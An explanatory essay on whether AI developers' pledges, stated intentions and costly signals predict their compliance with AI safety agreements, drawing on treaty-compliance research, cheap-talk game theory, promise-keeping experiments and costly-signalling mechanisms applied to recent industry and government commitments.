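# Whether Stated Intentions and Early Signals Predict Compliance with AI Safety Agreements

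## What would it mean for a promise to predict compliance?

AI safety agreements are promises about how companies and governments will build, test and control the most capable AI systems. Some companies publish their own policies, some sign pledges drawn up with a government, and governments issue joint declarations. Few of these promises carry a legal penalty, and most concern conduct that has not happened yet. A ministry deciding whether to legislate, or a rival deciding whether to slow down, has to judge in advance how far to rely on them.

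On 3 December 2026, for example, White House officials met six companies that had signed a safety accord two months earlier. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A government deciding that week whether to trust the companies or write its own rules would have had little to go on beyond their signatures and past behaviour. According to a brief on signalling from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, this judgement is hard because private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, their incentives may diverge from those of their home state, and the risk of miscalculation grows as everyone competes to deploy more capable systems. An observer is exposed if it trusts a party that later breaks its promise, and may race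 needlessly if it distrusts one that would have complied.

A stated intention is a public or private statement of what a party plans to do, whether or not it is bound to do it. An early signal is a wider category that includes any statement or act, before or soon after signing, from which others infer how a party will behave later. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported. The announcement was a stated intention about one model, and also an early signal for anyone wondering how Anthropic would treat its other promises. A voluntary commitment is a published promise that carries no legal penalty for breaking it. Compliance is conduct that matches what the text of a commitment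 requires, whatever the reason for it.

### Sincerity, conformity and causation

People who say that a promise "worked" may mean that the promiser was sincere, that later conduct matched the text, or that the promise caused the conduct. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Political scientists who study treaties mostly study whether conduct matches the text. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) starts from Oran Young's 1979 definition, under which a party complies when its actual behaviour conforms to prescribed behaviour and violates when it departs significantly. The paper distinguishes compliance from implementation, which is the adoption of domestic rules meant to bring compliance about, and from effectiveness, since parties can comply fully with a poorly designed agreement and leave a problem such as pollution about as bad as before. The definition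 does not depend on sincerity, so a party may try in good faith to comply and still fall short of what the text prescribes.

Compliance with a treaty can be weak evidence that the treaty changed anyone's behaviour. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly the level the industry wanted to catch anyway, and compliance was nearly perfect. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) attributes this to quotas that wrote existing behaviour into law. He also cites the former Soviet Union, where economic collapse cut both output and pollution and so produced perfect compliance with many environmental treaties that nobody had acted to implement. Raustiala warns against assuming that such compliance would last, because the economies would almost certainly recover.

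A promise can also change behaviour without being kept. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (2014) defines effectiveness as whether law has changed a state's behaviour, and a rule can do that without anyone complying with it. For example, a developer that promises six months of testing before each release might break that promise but still lengthen its testing from one month to four because of it.

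To predict compliance, a promise only has to correlate with it. If the only developers who sign a pledge to test their models are those who already meant to test them, signing is an excellent predictor of testing but has no effect on it. That is enough for a government deciding whether to rely on an existing pledge, but a government deciding whether to spend a year negotiating a new one also needs to know what the companies would have done anyway. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, therefore recommend disclosures that would show whether a commitment changed what companies did. Sincerity matters to both governments only indirectly, because they cannot observe it and a sincere developer may later change its mind or run short of money.

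Some scholars reject conformity with rules as the measure of compliance. Kingsbury (1998), in *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions of International Law*, objects that this measure presupposes a theory in which law is a body of rules, so a different theory of law would call for a different concept of compliance. The objection has some force for AI pledges, which mostly are not law and whose readers often care more about the spirit than the letter. But a forecast needs an outcome that people can agree on even if they disagree about nearly everything else, and comparing conduct with the text of a pledge comes closest to providing one.

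### How far a signal should move an estimate

A forecast of compliance can start from a base rate, the share of comparable past promises that were kept. A signal then changes the forecast according to its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which parties that will comply send the signal divided by the rate for parties that will not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the odds of compliance after seeing the signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

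Suppose that 100 of 200 developers will keep a safety promise and 100 will break it. Of the future keepers, 95 sign a public pledge. So do 85 of the future breakers, because signing is easy and refusing looks bad. Since 95 of the 180 signers will keep the promise, seeing a developer's signature raises an observer's estimate that it will comply from 50% to about 53%. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.12, which turns even odds into odds of 1.12 to 1, or about 53%.

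Now suppose companies can send a signal that breakers dislike sending, such as paying outside evaluators to work inside the company and publish what they find. Sixty of the keepers and ten of the breakers send it. Of these 70 companies, 60 will keep their word, so the estimated chance that a sender will comply rises to about 86%. The likelihood ratio is six. Fewer keepers send this signal than sign the pledge, but it is far better evidence because the strength of a signal depends on how the keepers' rate compares with the breakers'.

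Not sending a signal is also evidence. Only 20 of the 200 companies refuse the pledge, and five of those are keepers, so a refusal lowers the estimated chance that a company is a keeper to 25%. A pledge that almost every company signs is therefore informative mainly about the few that refuse. Not sending the harder signal is weaker evidence, since 40 of the 130 companies that do not send it are keepers, or about 31%.

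The estimate depends as much on how often comparable promises have been kept as on the signal. If only a fifth had been kept, the easy pledge would raise the estimate from 20% to about 22%, and the harder signal would raise it to 60%. It would take about sixteen pledges with a likelihood ratio of 1.12 to equal one signal with a ratio of six, and only if the pledges were independent, which is unlikely when the same policy team signs all of them.

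All these figures are invented. In practice, nobody knows which developers will keep their promises, so an observer has to estimate both the base rate and the ratio from older promises. That requires deciding which older promises are comparable and whether their makers kept them.

### Four kinds of commitment

AI commitments differ in who can change their text and who can punish a breach, so a record of compliance with one kind may poorly predict compliance with another.

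A company's own policy binds it least, because the company can rewrite it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, which the company calls a "voluntary framework".

When a company makes a pledge to a government, the government at least has a copy and a reason to ask about it. The accord behind the December meeting is a pledge of this kind. Six companies signed it with President Trump in September, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Wang and colleagues point out that, without penalties, a company can decline to take part, claim to take part and do nothing, carry out some of the measures, or carry them out in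 a way that outsiders cannot verify.

No single author can settle what a declaration between governments means. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Each government then published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for the technology, with the next exchange "by November", while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November". The difference is harmless here, but it would matter more if the two texts described a limit on weapons. Officials also voice hopes that are not part of such declarations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and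 competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an expectation is a stated intention, and a country that fails to meet it has not breached anything.

Binding laws and treaties impose duties that others can enforce. The European Union's AI Act is the usual example, and Wang and colleagues treat it as the clear exception to the voluntary approaches they survey. But voluntary promises can become law. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), company frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act and for two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Once lawmakers have made a company's promise binding, its compliance is weak evidence of whether it would have kept the same promise voluntarily.

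### Broken, revised or never tested

Even with the right comparison group, someone has to score each promise, and the wording is the first obstacle. Simmons notes that treaty texts often permit a range of interpretations of what the parties owe. The September accord specified no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported, so a company with a lenient evaluator may match the text as well as one with a strict evaluator. One of the December milestones is worded even more loosely. In the White House's words, as CNA quoted them, each company "will aim to have" a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, so a company that aims for that date and misses it can still comply.

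Wang and colleagues met the same problem when they scored the pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023. They split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two people scored 16 companies on each. The scorers at first agreed on 363 of 480 scores (75.6%), and ambiguous wording was a main source of the disagreements. For instance, the companies had committed to "protecting children". Meta earned that point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

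Some promises have no written wording. Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Observers can treat his remark as an early signal, but they have no published text against which to score compliance.

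Much of the relevant conduct is also private. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a zero on their scale means that they found insufficient public evidence, not necessarily a breach. Some of this silence is reasonable, because a company that fully described how it guards its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) would help anyone who wanted to steal them. Disclosure can also mislead. Raustiala mentions in a footnote later evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whaling catch data to appear compliant, which makes the near-perfect whaling record look worse.

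Some promises apply only if a certain condition is met. The 2023 pledges included one on marking AI-generated sound and images, and the 16 companies averaged 92.2% on it, the highest average for any commitment. But half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and the eight that did averaged 83.9%. Similarly, it can take years for any model to reach a threshold in a safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced the first model that the company had placed at that level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. A review of the Critical-level promises a year earlier would have found no breach, but that would have been almost no evidence of whether OpenAI would keep them.

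Finally, the maker may change the promise before it falls due. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic released a substantially rewritten version on 24 February 2026 that made pausing conditional on what competitors do. Revisions can also tighten a promise. In April 2026, according to its change log, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to approve the choice of external reviewers.

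Broken, revised and untriggered promises need separate labels. A party breaks a promise when the promise is in force, its condition has arisen, and the party's conduct departs from the text. It revises a promise when it changes the text before the condition arises or the deadline arrives, and its conduct may then match every version. If the condition never arises, the promise is never triggered, and the party complies without doing anything. The score for a revised promise depends on which version is used. If a rival held back in 2024 because of a 2023 text, the developer's compliance with the 2026 text doesn't help that rival. An observer who plans to rely on a promise should therefore score it against the wording on the day of reliance.

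The base rate depends on how promises are labelled. Suppose that companies made ten promises, kept three when the test came, broke two, revised two beforehand and never faced the condition in the other three. If every promise that nobody broke counts as kept, the base rate is 80%. Counting only the five that came to a test gives 60%, and adding the two revisions as failures gives 43%. The counting rule can therefore move the starting estimate by 37 percentage points on the same facts, while a signature on the easy pledge, with its ratio of 1.12, would move it by less than three. Simmons describes the same difficulty for treaties, where it is far from clear what the denominator of a compliance rate should be. She adds that compliance with court rulings is easier to measure, but that the governments that submit to a court are probably those already willing to give way.

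## When does a statement that costs nothing carry information?

A developer can publish the sentence "we test every model before release" in a minute and still release an untested model. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that it is free to make and does not itself limit what the speaker can do. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that a free statement still affects what the speaker ends up with, because listeners act on what they hear. When the two sides want similar things, a speaker who misleads the listener also hurts herself. Farrell and Rabin reject the view that an observer can learn nothing from cheap talk, even though a developer that plans to cut corners can publish the same sentence. They also reject the opposite view, that communication reliably leads people to good outcomes.

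In one of their examples, a company must place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will tell the company her true ability, and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so her claim conveys no information. Speaking is free in both versions, but her claim is informative only if she would not want the company to believe it when it is false.

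### How much exaggeration talk can survive

Most real cases fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of them, in which an informed sender makes a statement and a receiver then takes an action that affects both. Suppose the sender is a developer that knows how cautious it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the receiver is a government that initially thinks every value equally likely. After hearing the developer, the government chooses how much to rely on it, also from 0 to 1, and wants its reliance to equal the developer's true caution. The developer wants slightly more reliance than that, by an amount b that both sides know. In the simplest version, each side's loss is the squared difference between the reliance chosen and the reliance it wanted.

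Exact statements don't work here. If the government took numbers at face value, a developer at 0.5 would announce 0.5 + b, and if the government learned to subtract b, the developer would add more. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the developer reveals only which of several ranges its caution falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, later found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.)

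The size of b limits how many ranges there can be. The government sets its reliance at the midpoint of the range the developer states. A developer exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two statements, so the reliance it wants, which is the boundary plus b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1. Two ranges therefore require b < 1/4, and if b is 1/4 or more, the government learns nothing from talk.

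At b = 0.1, two messages are possible but three are not, because three would need 1.2 to be less than 1. The boundary between the two messages is 0.3. Developers below it in effect say "we are not very cautious", and the government relies on them at 0.15. The rest say "we are cautious", and the government relies on them at 0.65. A developer at 0.25 would like a reliance of 0.35. It tells the truth because that leaves it only 0.20 below the reliance it wants, while claiming to be cautious would put it 0.30 above. The two messages remove about 63% of the government's initial uncertainty, measured as variance. At b = 0.2 the boundary drops to 0.1, so nine developers in ten say they are cautious, and the messages remove only about 27%.

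At b = 0.1, a developer that admits to little caution places itself within 30% of the scale, while one that claims to be cautious could be anywhere in the remaining 70%. An observer should therefore learn more from the admission than from the claim. This fits the earlier example, where refusing an easy pledge was more informative than signing it.

These results hold only if too much exaggeration would hurt the developer. The developer at 0.25 tells the truth because too much reliance would hurt it, as a job beyond her abilities would hurt Sally. Something similar may be true of a company that would win a government contract requiring security it cannot provide. But if more trust brings only benefits, such as lighter regulation and better press, a developer wants as much trust as it can get. Its statements then carry no information, as when Sally claims high ability regardless of the truth.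 Nearly all leading firms have signed AI pledges, as we would expect in that case, but we would expect the same if every firm were sincere.

Talk may convey nothing even when it could be informative. Farrell and Rabin note that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. They find this implausible among people who share a language. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

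### Statements about future conduct

Sally's ability is fixed before she speaks, but a developer that promises to delay a model can still change its mind, and its choice may depend on how rivals respond to the promise. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to statements about intentions. A statement is self-signalling if only a speaker who means it would want the listener to believe it. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to follow through.

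For example, suppose two developers want to report accidents to each other in a common format and don't much care which one. When the first says "we will use format A", it has no reason to say so unless it means it. Once the second believes it and adopts format A, the first benefits from following through. The statement passes both tests, so cheap talk is enough for the two developers to coordinate.

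"We will slow down if you do" is harder to judge. Whether it passes depends on what each developer would do if it knew the other would slow down. Farrell and Rabin give payoffs for two standard games, shown below. "Cooperate" stands for the choice that is best if both players make it.

| Payoff to one player | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
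| Stag hunt | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can safely catch rabbits alone. A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag gets a payoff of 9 from joining in and 8 from catching rabbits, so a promise to hunt stag is self-committing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects cooperation gets 8 by defecting and only 7 by cooperating, so a promise to cooperate is not self-committing. It is also not self-signalling, because each player wants the other to cooperate whatever she plans to do herself, and by this reasoning the promise should have no effect.

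The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk should also do nothing in the stag hunt. A hunter who has secretly decided on rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and only 7 if the other also hunts rabbits. She would urge the other to hunt stag whatever she intended, so the other hunter learns nothing from her urging. The listener has a lot to lose by wrongly trusting her, since hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that she will join in exceeds 7/8. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would help anyway.

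Experiments partly support each side. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) let both players announce a plan in a game with Aumann's structure. Charness (2000) reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that their players announced the cooperative choice 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time. Without communication, they made it 19% of the time. Even after both players had announced cooperation, only half of the choices were cooperative. In a similar game where a player planning to defect had nothing to gain from misleading the other, 96% of choices were cooperative after both had announced cooperation.

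Charness ran an experiment with 252 participants in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, with a new random pairing each time, one player marked a slip of paper to show an intended move, and then both players moved. Senders who announced cooperation then cooperated 94% of the time in a stag hunt and 10% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma. When Charness had senders in the stag hunt choose their move first and write the message afterwards, 63 of the 95 who had chosen to defect still announced cooperation, and cooperative announcements were true only 57% of the time.

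His counts also give the likelihood ratio of a cooperative announcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative announcement preceded 7 of the senders' 9 cooperative moves (78%) and 64 of their 81 uncooperative moves (79%). The ratio is almost exactly one, so the announcement carried no information. Cooperators and defectors had pooled, meaning that they sent the same signal. In the stag hunt, a cooperative announcement preceded 296 of 300 cooperative moves and 19 of 30 uncooperative ones, for a ratio of about 1.6. That is surprisingly low for a game in which 94% of cooperative announcements came true. Most of the benefit came from changing what people did rather than from sorting the sincere from the insincere. Only 35% of all moves were cooperative without messages, compared with 91% with them.

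### Which game are AI developers playing?

If developers face a stag hunt, each would rather be careful along with the others than race ahead alone, perhaps because it thinks a rushed system could harm everyone, including itself. Announcements could then help them slow down together, and an observer should expect developers to follow through on many of them. If they face a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it were sure the others had slowed down, so an observer should ignore the announcements and rely on the base rate of compliance.

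Public statements cannot show whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because developers in either game have reason to make the same statements. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, made pausing conditional on what competitors do. A developer in a stag hunt would write such a policy, but one in a prisoner's dilemma might also write it, since the condition gives it a reason not to pause. Developers may also differ in what they want, with one that is far ahead preferring joint caution and one that is behind preferring to catch up. A single developer determined to race can make joint caution fail for the rest.

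Whether a promise carries information also depends on who receives it. A developer that promises a rival to slow down may gain from keeping its word if the rival responds by slowing down too. If it promises a government that it will test its models, and the government responds by shelving a bill, the developer gets what it wanted whether or not it tests. Unless something else rewards testing, the promise fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests.

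Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin consider two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut output and keep it low until somebody cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, this plan is self-committing. But it isn't self-signalling, because a firm that intends to cheat also wants its rival to cut output. Farrell and Rabin still take the proposal seriously, because antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices and experiments generally support the suspicion that such talk helps firms collude.

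*Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) found that players in repeated games cooperated more, and expected more cooperation, when they could communicate. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against another person or an AI system and could send messages. They honoured promises to cooperate in 94–98% of cases but carried out threats to punish in only 50%. A conditional pledge between developers contains an implicit threat, so a rival might reasonably believe that a developer will slow down but doubt that it would respond firmly to cheating. Repetition helps only if the players expect another round. A developer has less reason to protect its reputation for later rounds if it believes that the first company to reach some capability will gain a permanent lead.

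### How often people keep promises

Communication greatly increases cooperation in experiments on social dilemmas, where each person gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), a meta-analysis of experiments from 1958 to 1992, found that discussion raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 effect sizes and found an average increase of about one standard deviation. The increase was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, and AI pledges are mostly written.

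These results do not fit well with the theory, which predicts that talk will not produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin suggest that when the stakes are moderate, people treat the game as a coordination problem, because many of them want to cooperate if the other player does. This tendency did not appear in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, where the only communication was an anonymous mark on a slip of paper.

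Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied promises more directly in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). The first player could end the game with $5 for each, or trust the second player. A trusted second player could keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. When second players could write a free-form message beforehand, the share choosing the generous option rose from 44% to 67%. The players never met again, so reputation cannot explain the difference. Charness and Dufwenberg argue that people feel guilty about disappointing expectations they helped create.

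Another explanation is that trustworthy people are more inclined to make promises. In *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) replaced half of the messages in a similar game with blank sheets, so the recipients never saw those promises. The people who had written them were still more trustworthy than people who had promised nothing. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that making a promise commits people to keeping it, whatever its effect on the recipient, but the result would be the same if promises only revealed who was already trustworthy. The distinction doesn't matter for forecasting, because promises would predict trustworthy behavior under either explanation.

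Readers tend to trust promises too much. *Promises and lies* reports an experiment in which outside readers judged written messages. Senders kept 58% of their promises, while about a third of those who sent only empty talk cooperated. Readers guessed the rate for empty talk fairly well but expected 71% of promisers to keep their word. Senders kept only 32% of promises that mentioned money and 35% of those that used inclusive words such as "us", and readers were furthest off about these two groups. The groups had only 22 and 23 messages, so their exact figures are imprecise.

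Other experiments found that people kept their promises much less often. Cason (2012) studied partnerships in which one partner controlled how the gains were divided and could offer the other a non-binding bonus. The offer doubled the rate at which both worked hard. The controlling partner most often offered an equal split but delivered it only about a quarter of the time. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) found that people who had agreed to cooperate before a game typically broke the agreement once the game began. Together, the experiments don't give a single base rate for how often people keep promises.

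### Which promises to believe

Television game shows offer larger stakes than laboratories can afford. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists played for jackpots averaging over $20,000. Each secretly chose to split or steal. If both split, they shared the money. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. The finalists could talk before choosing, and nearly everything they said about their plans was cheap talk.

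In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) used this show to test which wordings predicted cooperation. They expected players who planned to steal to prefer statements they could later defend as true over outright lies, so they classified statements as explicit or implicit and as conditional or unconditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I want us both to go home with something" implies a split without promising one, and a player who says "I'll split if you do" can steal and claim to have doubted the other. Players whose statements were implicit or conditional were less likely to cooperate. Similarly, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) found in *Deceptive Communication* that people with something to hide preferred evasion and partial truth to direct lies.

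Many AI promises have this malleable form. For example, the White House stated that companies "will aim to have" their boards review compliance, and on this evidence that wording deserves less weight than "will have" would. But in the repeated games, people usually kept their conditional promises. One likely reason is that players in a repeated game can see whether the condition was met in the last round, while a *Golden Balls* finalist has to choose without knowing whether it will be met. If so, "we will pause if our competitors pause" is more informative when outsiders can tell whether competitors have paused.

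Whether anyone asked for the promise also matters. In *Promises and cooperation*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010) studied another show built on a prisoner's dilemma. Forty percent of players volunteered a promise to cooperate, and they were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players who did not. If about 40% of all players cooperated, then roughly 70% of the volunteers did and 20% of the rest, which gives a volunteered promise a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Promises made in answer to a direct question from the presenter were uninformative. A pledge that a government drafts and invites companies to sign looks more like one of those answers than a volunteered promise. A commitment that a company makes before anyone demands it looks closer to a volunteered promise, but the parallel is loose because companies often volunteer promises in the hope of avoiding a demand.

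### From intention to behaviour

Even an honest statement of intention is an imperfect guide to behaviour. Paschal Sheeran's *Intention–Behavior Relations* (2002) pooled earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies, most of which asked people what they intended to do and later checked whether they had done it. Intentions explained about 28% of the variation in behaviour. In studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, about 47% of the people who intended to act did not, while about 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway, so behaviour was much easier to predict for people who did not intend to act.

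These studies mostly report correlations, and a person's habits could be driving both the intention and the behaviour. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran addressed this in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), which gathered 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. Persuading a developer's leaders to take safety more seriously may likewise change their sincere intentions more than it changes what the company does.

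### From individuals to firms and states

A firm has no single intention like the one a volunteer reports on a questionnaire. A policy team may write a pledge in good faith, while product managers, investors and a later chief executive decide whether to keep it. The people who break the pledge may not be the ones who made it, so the guilt that Charness and Dufwenberg describe may have little effect. Organisations also employ lawyers to make statements defensible under several readings, whereas game-show contestants have to word theirs on the spot. Laboratory participants usually act minutes after promising, for modest sums, while a developer may face the decisive choice years later with billions of dollars at stake.

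The stakes could matter less than one might expect. Van den Assem and colleagues found surprisingly high cooperation for sums that would matter a great deal in everyday life but looked small beside the show's largest jackpots. But they also found little sign that players cooperated more when they had reason to expect their opponent to cooperate. This weakens the hope that people treat a prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt when a lot of money is at stake.

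In some ways, the stated intentions of firms and states should be more informative than those of individuals. Firms and states keep written records, deal with the same counterparts for decades, and can instruct thousands of people to carry out a plan that an individual might forget. False statements made in other contexts can also hurt them. *Golden Balls* contestants who exaggerated the value of their hidden cash balls met with less cooperation, according to *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, and only 82 of 429 contestants in the penultimate round lied about their cash balls. A company with a long public record gives observers far more chances to catch an exaggeration than a contestant does.

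*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models rival states that are unsure whether the other side is hostile. It proves that in the basic version of the model, messages that cost nothing convey no information. Every kind of sender, including one that will attack regardless, wants the other side to be cooperative, so all of them would send the same reassuring message. The paper also proves that messages become partly informative once sending the reassuring one costs a hostile state even slightly more than it costs a peaceful one.

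## What makes a signal costly enough to believe?

A costly signal is a statement or act that carries a burden an insincere party would be less willing to accept than a sincere one. Even a very expensive signal gives an observer no evidence of a developer's sincerity if an insincere developer would be just as willing to spend the money.

Consider a developer that gains 10 if a government believes it is careful, perhaps because the government then regulates it more lightly. The signal would cost a careful developer 6 and a careless one 14. A careful developer comes out 4 ahead by sending it, while a careless one would lose 4 and keeps quiet. The two types separate, and a government that sees the signal knows that a careful developer sent it. The general condition is:

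cost to a sincere sender < gain from belief < cost to an insincere sender

If the signal costs both types 6, both come out 4 ahead by sending it, so both send it and the government learns no more than it would from a free statement. If it costs both of them 14, neither sends it. According to *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026), that outcome also helps insincere senders, because sincere ones then fall back on weaker signals that insincere ones can gain by copying.

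In practice, the cost of a signal varies between companies. If careless developers' costs are spread evenly between 6 and 14 and the gain from sending the signal is 10, half of them will find it worth sending. If every careful developer also sends it, the likelihood ratio is two, and seeing the signal raises the probability of compliance from 50% to only 67%.

The gain from being believed can also differ between developers. A careless developer may value the government's trust more because it has more to hide. If trust is worth 20 to it, it will send a signal that costs it 14, for a net gain of 6. A signal that costs everyone 12 would then attract only the careless developer, since trust is worth just 10 to the careful one. A government that understood this would take the signal as evidence of carelessness, and neither developer would have a reason to send it.

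### Four ways to pay

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly. A state ties its hands when it creates a cost that it will bear only if it later breaks its word. It sinks costs when it bears a cost now that it cannot recover, whatever it does next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the amount depends on its later conduct. Combining the two distinctions gives four mechanisms, including Fearon's two. CSET applied all four to AI.

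| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise on the cost | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

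CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well, but senders bear sunk and instalment costs even when they keep their word.

Tying hands costs an honest sender less than any other mechanism. A developer that promises to test every model, and does so, never incurs the penalty for breaking the promise. Suppose a careless developer would gain 10 by promising, but a breach would lose it customers worth 14. It should not make the promise if it is sure to be caught. But if outsiders detect only half of all breaches, the expected loss is 7, which is less than the gain, so the careless developer promises too. How much a public pledge signals therefore depends on how likely outsiders are to detect a breach.

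Pure sunk costs are rare, as Fearon acknowledged. CSET's example of testing facilities shows why. If a facility costs 14 to build, a developer that intends to test its models there saves 8 it would have spent on testing elsewhere, so its net cost is 6. A developer that leaves the facility idle loses all 14. These are the two costs in the opening example, and they differ only because the first developer uses the facility. The facility is therefore partly a reducible cost in Quek's scheme. If the same computers could also train more profitable products, the developer that does no testing would recover its money too, and the difference would disappear. An observer assessing such an investment should ask what it would be worth to a company that does not intend to comply.

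Instalment costs have a different weakness, because the sender may stop paying. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which signals a commitment to defend the host country. Quek estimates that maintaining one such base in Europe costs about $260 million a year, while building the specialised storage at existing bases there cost $384 million in total. Most of the cost is therefore still unpaid when the signal is sent. Some instalments are hard to escape, as when dismantling a base costs more than keeping it. Others are easy to cancel, and Quek suggests that these need the support of tied hands. A company that announces five years of outside monitoring has not yet paid for any of it, so an observer would want to know what the company would lose by cancelling in the second year.

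### Anthropic's delay of Claude

CSET's case study of language models gives two examples of companies going beyond public statements. OpenAI published a "system card", a document about the model's safety, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude, until another company had put out a similarly capable product. The study classes the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and concludes that the delay made the company's safety commitments more credible.

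According to NDTV, Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and held it back because a release could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he estimated that the world "gained a few months" and said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision.

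The delay was a separating signal only if a less careful company would have released the same model sooner. A lead in consumer AI is a lot to give up, but Anthropic could not have known in 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so it may have thought it was giving up much less. A company whose product was unreliable would also have waited, for reasons unrelated to racing. Amodei's explanation, if true, would rule that out, but a less careful company could have said the same thing.

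The delay also ended as soon as a competitor moved. An observer could infer from this that Anthropic was reluctant to start a race, but not that it would stay out of one. The conditional pause in its February 2026 policy fits that narrower reading. The delay that Amodei announced in November 2026 raises the same difficulty. An observer would have to estimate how much Anthropic loses by delaying, and whether a careless company in its position would accept the same loss, to judge how much weight to give it.

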